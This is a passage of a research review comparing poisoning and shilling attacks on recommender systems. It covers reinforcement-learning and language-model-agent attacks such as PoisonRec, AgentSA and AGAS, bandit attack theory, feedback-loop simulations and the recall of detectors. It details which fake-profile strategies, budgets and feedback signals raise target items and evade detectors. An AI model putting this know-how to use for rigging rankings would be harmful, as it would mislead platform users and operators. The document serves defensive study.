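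The researchers tested nine attacks on five recommenders and four data sets, with ten runs each. The table shows the number of recommenders on which PoisonRec had a higher HR@50 than two simple attacks.

| PoisonRec scored higher than | DouBan | Epinions | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random profiles | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 15 of 20 |
| Profiles with popular items | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 20 |

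Eleven out of 20 is about what chance would give, but individual results varied widely. On DouBan, PoisonRec scored 0.0146 against one contrastive recommender, compared with 0.0034 for the popular-item recipe. On MovieLens-1M, it scored 0.0048 against another contrastive recommender, compared with 0.0072 for the recipe. On Yelp, PoisonRec never scored above 0.0002, or two users in 10,000, so the ranking there hardly matters.

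CLeaR had the highest HR@50 in 19 of the 20 cases, but it also had the most information. When it had to practise on a surrogate with a different architecture, CLeaR still beat PoisonRec on all five recommenders on DouBan. In the closest case, CLeaR scored 0.0166 and PoisonRec scored 0.0146. CLeaR still used the real users' training data in this setting, which PoisonRec does not need.

### PoisonRec against recipes and language models

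A newer comparison is more favourable to PoisonRec. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, tested PoisonRec against recipes, older learning attacks and three attacks that use language models. Those three are AgentSA, in which a language model plays each fake user; AgentAttack, in which a language model chooses among profiles that older attacks have generated; and their own attack, AGAS.

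The researchers gave all attacks the same number of fake users and the same unpopular target items, and retrained the recommender the same way after each attack. The table gives HR@10, averaged over five runs. MF, NeuMF, GMF and NCF are matrix factorisation or neural extensions of it, and Genome 2021 is another MovieLens data set.

| Data and recommender | No attack | Random | Popular items | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
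|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, MF | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 0.0062 | 0.0134 | 0.0127 | 0.0136 | 0.0400 |
| MovieLens-100K, NeuMF | 0.0022 | 0.0047 | 0.0068 | 0.0115 | 0.0125 | 0.0121 | 0.0350 |
| MovieLens-1M, GMF | 0.0009 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 | 0.0076 | 0.0082 | 0.0088 | 0.0226 |
| MovieLens-1M, NCF | 0.0008 | 0.0020 | 0.0029 | 0.0055 | 0.0072 | 0.0068 | 0.0176 |
| Amazon, MF | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0020 | 0.0058 | 0.0056 | 0.0057 | 0.0161 |
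| Amazon, NCF | 0.0005 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0048 | 0.0049 | 0.0052 | 0.0150 |
| Genome 2021, GMF | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 | 0.0023 | 0.0029 | 0.0027 | 0.0082 |
| Genome 2021, NeuMF | 0.0005 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 | 0.0032 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0115 |
| Netflix, MF | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.0027 | 0.0056 | 0.0063 | 0.0061 | 0.0182 |
| Netflix, NeuMF | 0.0007 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.0057 | 0.0065 | 0.0069 | 0.0196 |

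PoisonRec beat the popular-item recipe in all ten tests, with scores 1.6 to 2.9 times as high. It also beat PGA, a white-box gradient attack from 2016, in four of the ten, a good result for an attack that needs no knowledge of the recommender. Much of the difference from the CLeaR study probably comes from the choice of recommenders, since that study used contrastive and graph-based models. Nguyen and colleagues also tested those types, but did not test PoisonRec on them.

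The gains are small in absolute terms. If the rates held for all 943 MovieLens-100K users, the target would appear in the top ten for about 2 users without an attack, 4 with random profiles, 6 with the popular-item recipe, 13 with PoisonRec and 38 with AGAS. On Genome 2021 with GMF, PoisonRec's advantage over the recipe is about one user in a thousand.

Whether PoisonRec's seven extra users in 943 justify its training depends on what a fake account costs. When fake accounts equal 1 percent of real users on MovieLens-100K with MF, each one adds the target to about 0.4 more lists with the recipe, 1.2 with PoisonRec and 3.8 with AGAS. That favours PoisonRec over the recipe if its training is free, but the number of training rounds isn't reported, nor is whether the budget covers the accounts used in them.

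AgentSA's result is the least favorable to reinforcement learning. AgentSA gets no feedback on whether its attack is working, yet it scored higher in eight of the ten tests than PoisonRec, which is built around such feedback. Most of the margins are small, so the two are perhaps about equal on this evidence. The comparison comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who designed neither attack.

### How AGAS uses feedback

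In AGAS (Agentic Group Attack System), one language model coordinates a group of fake accounts, and other language-model agents choose what each account does. In every round, the coordinator looks at recommendation lists shown to some of the fake accounts, estimates whether the target is rising and whether the system seems to be discounting the group's activity, and adjusts the plan. AGAS adapts by reading a record of earlier rounds, without training any model during the attack, whereas PoisonRec changes the weights of its policy network.

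This means AGAS takes much less computation to prepare. Nguyen and colleagues used 18 rounds and report that moving the target into the top ten took about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (the units of text a language model processes). AgentAttack needed millions. On a live service that updates once a day, 18 rounds would take 18 days.

The hit ratio rose with each additional round, but the accumulation of fake interactions could explain this even if the attacker learned nothing. Removing the feedback signals, the memory or the coordinator lowered the score, most of all with the smallest language model, which suggests that the adaptation helps. However, the researchers didn't test early and late choices separately.

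It's also unclear whether an outsider could obtain all the feedback AGAS uses. AGAS tracks changes in the target's average rank relative to its rank before the attack, but top-ten lists alone wouldn't show the rank of an unpopular item. The attack also uses the share of its actions that the system accepts, which a real service may not disclose. The researchers state that AGAS never has access to the lists of the users on whom they measure success, so the scores at least don't come from training on the test users.

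The other attacks had different access:

| Attack | Response to the recommender | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Random and popular-item profiles | None | At most, which items are popular |
| PoisonRec | Learns from the target's visible responses by design; access in this study not stated | None about the algorithm |
| PGA | None after injection | The recommender's gradients |
| AgentSA | Sees which items the system offers, but not whether the attack works | Item descriptions |
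| AgentAttack | Tests combinations on a surrogate | Profiles from older attacks |
| AGAS | Lists shown to its accounts, over 18 rounds | Ratings and links between items |

Using the same number of fake users therefore doesn't make the comparison equal. Nguyen and colleagues also matched the number of interactions across the language-model attacks, but don't mention doing so for PoisonRec. PoisonRec would have been far from fully trained after only 18 rounds, but if it had thousands, AGAS beat it with much less feedback.

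### A threefold lead or a fifth

AGAS scored 2.8 to 3.6 times as high as PoisonRec, and about three times as high as AgentSA. Another experiment in the same paper gives a much smaller lead over AgentSA. Nguyen and colleagues ran the three language-model attacks with six different models and found these HR@10 scores:

| Language model | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0344 | 0.0352 | 0.0415 |
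| GPT-5.1 | 0.0345 | 0.0338 | 0.0406 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0334 | 0.0330 | 0.0395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0306 | 0.0312 | 0.0370 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.0265 | 0.0270 | 0.0316 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0178 | 0.0186 | 0.0224 |

In this test, AGAS scores only 18 to 26 percent higher than AgentSA. The researchers don't name the data set or recommender they used, but AGAS's best scores are close to the 0.0400 it got on MovieLens-100K with MF in the main comparison. AgentSA got 0.0127 in that comparison, less than it gets in this test with even the weakest language model. A weaker language model in the main comparison therefore can't explain why AgentSA scored lower there.

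If the two experiments used the same setting, the main comparison understates AgentSA, and AGAS gets most of its strength from having a capable language model choose the items, with feedback and coordination adding about a fifth. PoisonRec would then perform much worse than every language-model attack, including the one without feedback on success. If the settings differ, the threefold lead may hold in some cases but not others. Either way, the threefold figure is an unreliable estimate of how much adaptation adds.

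There are other reasons for caution. AGAS's score of 0.0400 has a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.0002, which is equivalent to about a fifth of one user out of 943. That is surprisingly precise for five runs of an attack that depends on language models, although averaging over several target items can reduce the noise. PoisonRec's interval is more than three times as wide. Some of the percentages also don't match the scores. The paper reports that AGAS improves on the best other attack by 187.8 percent on MovieLens-100K with MF, but an increase from 0.0136 to 0.0400 is 194 percent.

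### Language-model users without feedback

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, designed AgentSA for attackers who have no user data and can't see whether the attack is working. They argue that the periodic feedback that reinforcement learning needs is rarely available in practice. In AgentSA, a language model infers what kind of person would like the target item, then chooses, rates and reviews other items as that person might. The items the system shows still influence the resulting profile, but the attacker never adjusts the profile in response to the target's rank.

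An earlier version of the study, *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), calls the attack Agent4SR. The method and main scores are the same in both papers, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and three small Amazon datasets, with the number of fake users equal to 5 percent of the number of real users. NMF and NeuNMF learn from ratings alone, while the two dual-tower recommenders also use reviews. The table compares the HR@10 of AgentSA with that of the best simple attack in each case.

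| Recommender | Books: recipe / AgentSA | Car products: recipe / AgentSA | Pet supplies: recipe / AgentSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.1886 / 0.1891 | 0.0320 / 0.0618 | 0.1160 / 0.0934 |
| NeuNMF | 0.0438 / 0.0548 | 0.0142 / 0.0225 | 0.1575 / 0.1885 |
| Dual-tower, early fusion | 0.0074 / 0.0112 | 0.0028 / 0.0032 | 0.0232 / 0.0269 |
| Dual-tower, late fusion | 0.0057 / 0.0063 | 0.0033 / 0.0031 | 0.0205 / 0.0210 |

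AgentSA scored highest in 10 of the 12 cases, though often by a small margin. No recipe was best in every case, so an attacker who couldn't test the recipes in advance would do worse than their scores suggest. The study's baselines don't include a reinforcement learning attack.

The high rates on NMF partly reflect the budget. In the books data, 5 percent of users is about 172 fake accounts, all of which give the target the top rating, while the average book has about 12 real interactions. Even random profiles reached 0.0997 on NMF under those conditions. Gu and colleagues report no hit ratio for the system before the attack, so the size of the gain is unknown.

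The invented person seems to matter. With personalities assigned at random, HR@10 on the books data fell from 0.0112 to 0.0078 for the early-fusion recommender, close to the best recipe's 0.0074. A language model's general knowledge of who buys what can apparently replace some of what PoisonRec has to learn by trial and error. This would also explain why AgentSA did best on books, a subject that language models cover well.

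### Detector results

Nguyen and colleagues also checked how well five existing detectors find the fake accounts. The table gives each detector's recall, the share of fake accounts it flags, on MovieLens-100K. GAGE and MD-CBA look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and the other three examine profiles or their place in the data.

| Detector | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
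| BaseDetect | 0.920 | 0.905 | 0.892 | 0.345 |
| DHAGCN | 0.910 | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.330 |
| PCASelectUsers | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.295 |
| GAGE | 0.630 | 0.905 | 0.755 | 0.310 |
| MD-CBA | 0.615 | 0.910 | 0.738 | 0.300 |

The results on the other four data sets are similar, and AGAS's recall never exceeds 0.345. AgentSA is weak against group detectors, although Gu and colleagues, using two other detectors, had found it harder to detect than the simple recipes. Users simulated by a language model may look plausible individually but still resemble each other when they all follow the same instructions.

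The AGAS figures look odd. For BaseDetect, the paper gives a recall of 0.345, a precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) of 0.360 and an accuracy of 0.385. These fit a test in which about 485 of every 1,000 accounts were fake. The detector would then have flagged 167 fake accounts and 297 real ones, or 34 percent of the fake accounts and 58 percent of the real ones, so reversing its labels would have been more accurate. By the same calculation, BaseDetect flagged only about 5 percent of real users in the PoisonRec test. The paper doesn't explain why the detector flagged so many more real users when the attack changed.

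The mix of accounts in these tests also makes the detectors look better. On a service where 1 percent of accounts are fake, a detector that performed as BaseDetect did against PoisonRec would flag about 46 real users for every nine fake ones. High recall in these tests therefore doesn't mean an operator could simply delete every flagged account.

### Have attacks become stronger since 2020?

In the AGAS study, PoisonRec, from 2020, was still competitive with two language-model attacks published earlier in 2026. The better of the two scored between 2 percent below PoisonRec and 41 percent above it. AGAS, from September 2026, roughly tripled the scores. Slow progress followed by a jump for the researchers' own method is consistent with both real progress and uneven tuning of the attacks.

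Uneven tuning is a general problem in this field because researchers know their own attack's settings best and have more reason to improve them. Each new attack had the highest hit ratio in most tests in its own study: 19 of 20 for CLeaR, 10 of 12 for AgentSA and all 20 main tests for AGAS. Changing a single setting was enough to put KGAttack below PoisonRec. For a fair comparison, an independent group would have to tune every attack with the same effort, and nobody has yet done this for AGAS.

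Attacks have probably become somewhat stronger at a given budget. Language-model attacks are clearly easier to prepare because they need no policy training, and AgentSA also needs no data about other users. AGAS scored nearly twice as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with Gemma 2 2B, and more capable models have appeared since, so the same design may now do better.

All these scores measure the recommender just after the attack. Wang, Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that research concentrated on immediate effects, although later data and updates may dilute the poisoned data. None of the comparisons since then ranks attacks by how long the promotion lasts. An attack with the highest HR@10 could lose its effect faster than a lower-scoring one, for example if it relies on a few unusual links that new clicks soon outweigh.

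The budget for fake users may limit real attackers more than the method does. In their survey of attacks and defences, Wang and colleagues describe the usual 1 percent of users as a considerable expense, and AgentSA's main tests used 5 percent. On a service with a million users, 1 percent means 10,000 accounts. Some newer attacks need fewer. SUI-Attack injects a single fake user, and tests of IndirectAD went down to a poisoning ratio of 0.05 percent, which would be 500 accounts on the same service. An attacker who has to keep the accounts active through many rounds of feedback could gain more from that reduction than from a higher hit ratio at 1 percent.

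## Theory and simulations of recommenders that keep learning during an attack

Researchers have studied how an attack's effect changes as the recommender keeps learning. Theoretical work uses very simple learners called bandits, and simulations use artificial users.

### The cheapest attack on a bandit

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of K options and observes a reward for that option only. On a news site, the options could be articles and the reward could be 1 if the reader clicks. The learner has to balance showing the article with the best record against trying articles it knows little about. A common method, UCB (upper confidence bound), chooses the option with the highest value of

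$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the option's average reward so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has chosen it, *t* is the current round and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The second term is a bonus for options with few trials. It grows slowly with *t*, so UCB keeps returning to every option, but more and more rarely.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker sits between the users and the learner. It sees each choice and the true reward, and can subtract any amount from the reward before the learner receives it. It acts only when the learner chooses something other than the target, and then subtracts just enough to keep that option's average a safety margin below the target's. The target then looks best, so the learner chooses it nearly always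 and the attacker rarely has to act.

With high probability, UCB then chooses other options at most

$$(K-1)\left(2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T\right)$$

times in T rounds, where $\Delta_0$ is a margin that the attacker sets. With two options and $\Delta_0 = \sigma$, that is about 126 times in a million rounds and 147 times in ten million. The total amount the attacker subtracts also grows only with the logarithm of T. In a simulation with ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse of two options in all but two rounds, compared with 156 times without an attack. Most of the cost came near the start, when the attacker pulled the rival's average far down.

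In this model, raising the target's rewards would require much more manipulation than lowering its rivals' rewards. The learner chooses the target in nearly every round, so the attacker would have to alter the reward in nearly every round, and the total change would grow in proportion to T.

The logarithmic cost assumes powers that an attacker with only fake accounts lacks. Most importantly, the theorem's attacker controls every reward the learner observes, including those from real users, whereas fake accounts can add clicks but can't erase other people's. The attacker can also change a reward by any amount, while a real click or rating has a fixed range. The theorem doesn't cover what happens after an attack stops, because its attacker stays active until the last round. The model also leaves out amplification, since each option's true average reward stays the same however often users see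 it.

### Learners that tolerate some corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, worked on the opposite problem at about the same time. They pointed out that standard algorithms rely heavily on a few early observations. One such algorithm permanently drops an option once it looks clearly worse than another, so an attacker who corrupts only roughly the first log T of T rounds can make it drop the best option.

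Their own algorithm runs several learners, called layers, in parallel and picks one at random in each round. If the attacker causes 100 units of corruption in total, a layer used in 1 percent of rounds receives about one unit on average. Rarely used layers take longer to find the best option but are harder to mislead. When one of them rules out an option, the layers used more often drop it too.

The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. With high probability, the algorithm's regret is at most of the order of

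$$\sum_{a \neq a^*} \frac{K C \log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

where C is the total corruption, Δ(a) is how much worse option *a* is than the best option *a\**, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The loss grows in proportion to C, and the algorithm doesn't need to know C in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with logarithmic regret in the absence of an attack must suffer roughly linear damage from corruption. A robust bandit therefore limits the damage to something proportional to the attacker's effort, but it can't prevent it.

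This is compatible with the result of Jun and colleagues because the two attackers act at different times. The attacker in the robust model has to prepare its changes before the learner draws an option, and C counts the largest change in each round even if the learner chooses something else. A randomising learner might try a rival option at any time, so this attacker has to prepare a change in every round to keep the rival's rewards low, and C grows with T. The attacker of Jun and colleagues sees the choice first and makes a change only when the choice requires one.

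Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved the guarantee, and *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extended this kind of protection to learners that show a ranked list. However, Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, proved that an attacker that can change each reward can mislead even algorithms designed for rewards chosen by an adversary. The total change it makes to the rewards becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds, T.

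### When the attacker can only add records

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, took away the control over real rewards. Their attacker can only add fake records within the valid range, such as one-star ratings. It adds bad ratings to each rival until the rival's average falls below a cautious estimate of the target's. With high probability, UCB then ignores the rival until at least round

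$$\exp(N_i\,\delta_0^2)$$

where $N_i$ counts the rival's real and fake records and $\delta_0$ is a setting that the attacker chooses. With $\delta_0 = 0.2$, 200 records keep a rival out until about round 3,000, and 346 records keep it out until about round one million.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on ten films, with rewards based on MovieLens ratings and the least popular film as the target. For each of the nine rival films, the attacker waited until the learner had chosen it 346 times, injected one batch of the lowest ratings, and then injected nothing more for that film. Over a million rounds, the learner chose the target 99.68 percent of the time. The nine waiting periods account for roughly the remaining 0.32 percent, and the learner never returned to a rival after its ratings were injected. When the attacker injected the same number of fake ratings at random times, the learner chose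 the target only 0.02 percent of the time.

This experiment does measure a residual effect, which lasts to the end because a bandit gets ratings only for what it shows. Once it stops showing a film, no real ratings arrive to correct the film's average. On a real service, people also find items through search and links, so they can still rate items the recommender has stopped showing. Zeng and colleagues note that if such feedback keeps arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep injecting fake data at a steady rate too. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) proposes a defence with a similar diluting effect, but according to Zeng and colleagues it loses reward in proportion to T even when nobody attacks.

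The attack would also be hard to carry out on a large service. The attacker needs to know the learner's count and average for every option, which a black-box attacker can't see. It must suppress each rival separately, which is manageable with nine rival films but not with a catalogue of 17,000. If the system records clicks instead of ratings, the attacker would need fake views that end without a click, which Lykouris and colleagues describe as a form of click fraud in advertising.

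### Paying in advance for dilution

In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who injects fake records only before the learner goes live. All later feedback is real, so any effect of the attack comes from those initial records. The attacker can suppress rivals with bad ratings or promote the target with good ones, but later feedback dilutes the promotion. Suppose a film starts with 1,000 fake perfect ratings of 1, and only one in ten real viewers likes it. Its average falls to 0.55 after 1,000 real ratings, 0.19 after 9,000 and 0.109 after 99,000.

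If real users give the target almost the lowest possible reward, the attacker has to do both. Let ρ be the height above that lowest reward at which the attacker wants to hold the target until round T, and let R be the range of possible rewards. Holding the target there takes about Tρ/R fake top ratings, and keeping the other options below it takes about $9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T/\rho^2$ fake bottom ratings. A higher ρ makes suppression cheaper and promotion more expensive. The sum is smallest when two thirds of the fake records promote the target, and it then grows as

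$$T^{2/3}(K \log T)^{1/3}$$

With ten options, σ = 0.5 and R = 1, the leading term of the formula gives about 124,000 fake records for a million rounds, or one for every eight rounds. For a billion rounds, it gives about 14 million, or 1.4 percent of the rounds. Both numbers are far larger than logarithmic growth would give. If real users like the target reasonably well, their ratings help keep it recommended, and the number of fake records needed falls to the order of K log T. How long a promotion lasts with a given number of fake records therefore depends heavily on how much real users like the item.

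All these models treat users as interchangeable. They leave out both the similarities between users and items through which a collaborative filter spreads a fake profile's influence and any change in what users want.

### Retraining without an attacker

To see when amplification can make a promotion last, suppose every click on an item makes the recommender show it often enough to produce *g* more real clicks in the next round. With *g* = 0.5, 100 fake clicks produce 50 real clicks, then 25, then about 12, so real users double the attack's total effect but the promotion still fades. With *g* = 1.1, the same 100 clicks produce 110 in the next round and 259 in the tenth. A simulation can therefore show amplification without showing a lasting effect, and an attacker mainly wants to know whether *g* is above or below 1.

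Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated the feedback loop in online retail without an attacker. They started from six months of Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories, then simulated 24 months of purchases, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, a simulated user chose from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the user chose from a mixture of popular items, items they had bought before and random unfamiliar items.

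As the adoption rate rose, individual users spread their purchases more evenly, but total purchases became more concentrated on a few items under most recommenders. The effect was strongest with LightGCN, which reduced collective diversity by up to 28 percent and raised the average similarity between users by up to 110 percent. With NeuMF, by contrast, purchases at full adoption were about as concentrated as those of users who ignored recommendations, and users became up to 33 percent less similar. Barlacchi and colleagues note that an earlier field experiment on a retail site also found more variety for individuals but less overall.

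When users followed every recommendation, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and the purchase counts of all lower-ranked categories stayed at their initial values. In such a system, the feedback loop would preserve whatever ranking a short attack left behind. The attack could therefore benefit its target for a long time if it lifted the target into the top 20, but would have no benefit if the target reached only 21st place.

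The simulation doesn't test this, and some of its assumptions favour the loop. At full adoption, users always buy something from the list, however poorly it suits them, so they can't correct a bad list by ignoring it. The recommender also trains on only the latest four months of purchases, so fake purchases would drop out of the training data after four monthly updates. Any promotion that remained would have to come from real purchases.

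### CoSimRec: 30 steps with and without an attack

Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) added attackers to a loop of this kind in *CoSimRec*. They started from public data on news (MIND), films (MovieLens) and music (LastFM). The main experiments had 200 simulated users and 1,000 items, 40 of which were targets. Each of the 30 steps went as follows.

1. The attacker's accounts interact with the target items.
2. The recommender updates.
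3. Each real user (in this simulation, any user the attacker doesn't control) gets a list of ten items.
4. The real users click, like, comment or share, with probabilities that depend on such things as their interests and the item's quality and popularity.
5. The recommender updates again on these responses.

The main measure is the share of places in real users' lists that target items occupy. Li and colleagues paired every attack with an attack-free run that used the same users, items and random seed, and defined lift as the difference between the two shares. A lift of 0.1 means target items took, on average, one more place in a list of ten. The table gives the average lift over ten seeds for the stronger attack, in which the accounts concentrated 1,120 interactions on shared targets within short periods. Popularity ranking uses accumulated activity, and feedback ranking also uses each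 user's interests, the activity of similar users, freshness and quality.

| | Random ranking | Popularity ranking | Feedback ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.0001 | 0.0258 | 0.0838 |
| MovieLens | −0.0003 | 0.1407 | 0.1556 |
| LastFM | 0.0002 | 0.4702 | 0.3936 |

Random ranking ignores the fake interactions, so its near-zero lift is a useful check on the method. Under popularity ranking on LastFM, the attack raised the targets' share of places by almost 50 percentage points. The run had at most 60,000 places, so this is up to 28,000 extra appearances, or about 25 for every fake interaction. This ratio alone isn't evidence of amplification, because a popularity ranker shows a promoted item to everyone even if nobody clicks on it.

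The lift also depended heavily on the type of model. On LastFM, it was 0.2588 for one matrix factorisation model and 0.0148 for another that learned to rank items in pairs. A weaker attack with 552 interactions spread over time usually achieved less, but it differed in both volume and timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination. The lift on LastFM fell when Li and colleagues increased the number of users to 1,000 and kept the attacker's budget fixed.

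### Continued injection or amplification?

The matched runs show that the attack caused the lift, but they don't separate the effects of the fake interactions from those of real users' responses to them. Li and colleagues report no run in which the recommender ignores these responses. They conclude from their tests of the user model that exposure depends mainly on the ranking method and the coordinated activity. The main results are therefore evidence of what continued injection can do, but it is unknown how much real users' responses amplified the attack.

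CoSimRec also doesn't measure how much of the effect remains after an attack stops, because the attacker's accounts act at all 30 steps in every reported run.

All three data sets use the same user model, which Li and colleagues didn't calibrate on real behaviour. When they replaced it on MIND with a model fitted to real news clicks, the lift under feedback ranking rose from 0.0853 to 0.1020. So the result doesn't seem to depend on one exact click model, although the fitted model was only a little better than guessing at predicting which articles people would click (0.59, where guessing scores 0.5). In another test, GPT-5 nano scored the possible responses of influential users, and the lift was only 0.0019, with an interval that included zero. That test ran for three steps, which may have been too few for the attack to build up.

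### A threshold in a retrained graph model

Li and colleagues also attacked LightGCN, this time with fake profiles and retraining. They promoted three obscure, three moderately popular and three popular MovieLens films, one at a time. Each profile contained the target and 20 popular films. The table gives the average lift over five seeds.

| Fake profiles | Obscure targets | Medium targets | Popular targets |
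|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 20% | 0.0021 | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |
| 25% | 0.0353 | 0.0341 | 0.0355 |
| 30% | 0.0324 | 0.0324 | 0.0333 |

These figures aren't comparable with the 0.470 on LastFM, where 40 targets could fill the lists. A single film can take only one place in each list, so with lists of ten its lift can't exceed 0.1, and 0.035 would put it in roughly one list in three. The jump between 20 and 25 percent is large, but the small decline at 30 percent could be due to chance. Profiles without the popular films had almost no effect at any size. Even 20 percent is 20 times the 1 percent budget that many attack studies allow, so in this test an attacker with a typical budget would have gained nothing.

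A separate test without the feedback loop suggests why the effect can appear suddenly. On a smaller MovieLens data set, adding 5 percent fake profiles raised an obscure target by about 1,250 places, but the target entered nobody's top 20, so an attacker using spy accounts would have seen no progress. With 10 percent fake profiles, the target appeared in 5 percent of users' top-20 lists, and with 20 percent it appeared in 97 percent of them. The threshold probably depends on the data, the filler items and the retraining schedule.

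### What changing the ranking did

CoSimRec also tested changes to the ranking that might limit the attack. Lowering the scores of items with synchronised activity reduced the targets' share in all six combinations of data set and ranking method, and the smallest of the lower confidence bounds was a reduction of 7.9 percent. Penalties for low credibility, alone or combined with the others, removed more than 98 percent of the targets' share in several cases. But the credibility score came from the simulator, which had a record of which items were targets, so those figures are an upper limit on what a real service could achieve.

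Giving less weight to popularity had very uneven results, because it also affects items that are popular for ordinary reasons. Penalties for similar content and reranking for diversity often did nothing or increased the targets' share, since they can push down competing items instead of the targets.

The penalty for synchronised activity looks the most practical, but it relied on an error-free signal in the simulation. Real fans also act together when a favourite musician releases an album, and Li and colleagues recommend using such signals for review or mild restrictions rather than automatic removal. The simulated attackers also didn't adapt to the penalty. An attacker that learned from the falling exposure could spread out its activity, which would weaken the signal but might also weaken the attack.

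### The Like Trap: posts that likes carry into the feed

Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, come closer to isolating amplification because their attacker acts only once, before the simulation starts. The users are language-model agents that manage social media accounts. The attacker adds posts instead of fake profiles, and the recommender doesn't retrain a model. It changes its recommendations by using each agent's recent likes in the score:

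$$s(u,p) = \text{sim}(u,p)\left(1 + \frac{w}{|L|}\sum_{q\in L}\text{sim}(p,q)\right)$$

Here sim measures similarity between texts, *u* is the user's profile, *p* is a post, L holds the last five liked posts and *w* is normally 1. The 100 highest-scoring posts become candidates, and the agent sees ten of them, chosen at random.

The attacker knows the user's profile and writes posts in five stages. The first stage closely matches the profile, and each later stage matches it a little less but stays similar to the stage before. Suppose an ordinary post needs a similarity of 0.8 to the profile to become a candidate. A later-stage post with a similarity of 0.7 would not become one without likes. But if the agent has just liked five posts from the previous stage, and the later-stage post has a similarity of 0.95 to them, its score rises to 0.7 × 1.95 = 1.37. If those liked posts have a similarity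 of 0.75 to the profile, the ordinary post's score rises to only about 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, and the later-stage post passes it.

The chain can't go down indefinitely. Xing and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a poisoned post needs a similarity to the profile of at least

$$\frac{\sigma_*}{2-\sigma_*^2}$$

where $\sigma_*$ is the similarity an ordinary post needs. For 0.8, the limit is 0.59.

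The experiment tested 50 user profiles over 400 rounds, with about 2,000 ordinary posts and 40 poisoned posts per stage. With GPT-5.4-nano as the agent, likes for posts from the first two stages came mostly in rounds 1 to 100. Stage 3 appeared in rounds 50 to 150, stage 4 in rounds 100 to 200, and stage 5 mainly after round 100. The table shows when stage 5 posts first filled half of the ten-post feed, and how many of the 200 poisoned posts became candidates even though their similarity to the profile was too low.

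| Agent's model | First round with half the feed from stage 5 | Low-similarity posts that became candidates | Of these, liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 178.5 | 57.3 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 187.7 | 47.7 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 208.6 | 48.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222.4 | 68.3 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 233.8 | 52.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247.2 | 54.6 | 36.6 |

Other tables in the paper give 185.0 instead of 208.6 for GPT-5.4-nano, so small differences between the models probably mean little. On four other sets of posts, stage 5 took between 146 and 262 rounds to fill half the feed.

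The attacker does nothing after the start, so its learning or continued injection can't explain the later growth. The agent's likes could, but so could the shrinking pool of candidates, because the simulation removes each post once the agent has liked it and no new posts arrive. GPT-5.4-nano liked roughly 11 percent of what it saw. If that rate applies to each showing, it liked over 400 posts in 400 rounds, about a fifth of the total. Posts with lower similarity would then move up because better matches were gone. On a real platform, new posts would keep replacing the liked ones.

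A better test of amplification is to change how strongly the system responds to likes. When Xing and colleagues raised *w* from 0.2 to 1 and 5 with the same poisoned posts, stages 3 to 5 took over the feed sooner, which is good evidence that the likes themselves helped spread the posts. A longer history of 10 or 20 likes slowed the later stages somewhat, because older likes favoured the earlier stages. The chain was less essential than the theory suggests. When the attacker injected only the last stage, its posts still became candidates for 40 of the 50 users, probably because the agents had liked ordinary posts that resembled them.

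The agents didn't need to find the poisoned posts especially attractive. GPT-5.4-nano liked between 9.0 and 13.7 percent of them, depending on writing style, compared with 12.3 percent of closely matching ordinary posts. The agents' preference for similar posts mattered more. In one set of runs where agents could remember their recent likes, those told to prefer similar posts brought the later stages into the feed sooner, while those told to seek variety delayed them and let in far fewer low-similarity posts. One line in the prompt could therefore strengthen or weaken the amplification, and without human users, the study can't show which instruction is more realistic.

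## Evidence from deployed platforms and field experiments

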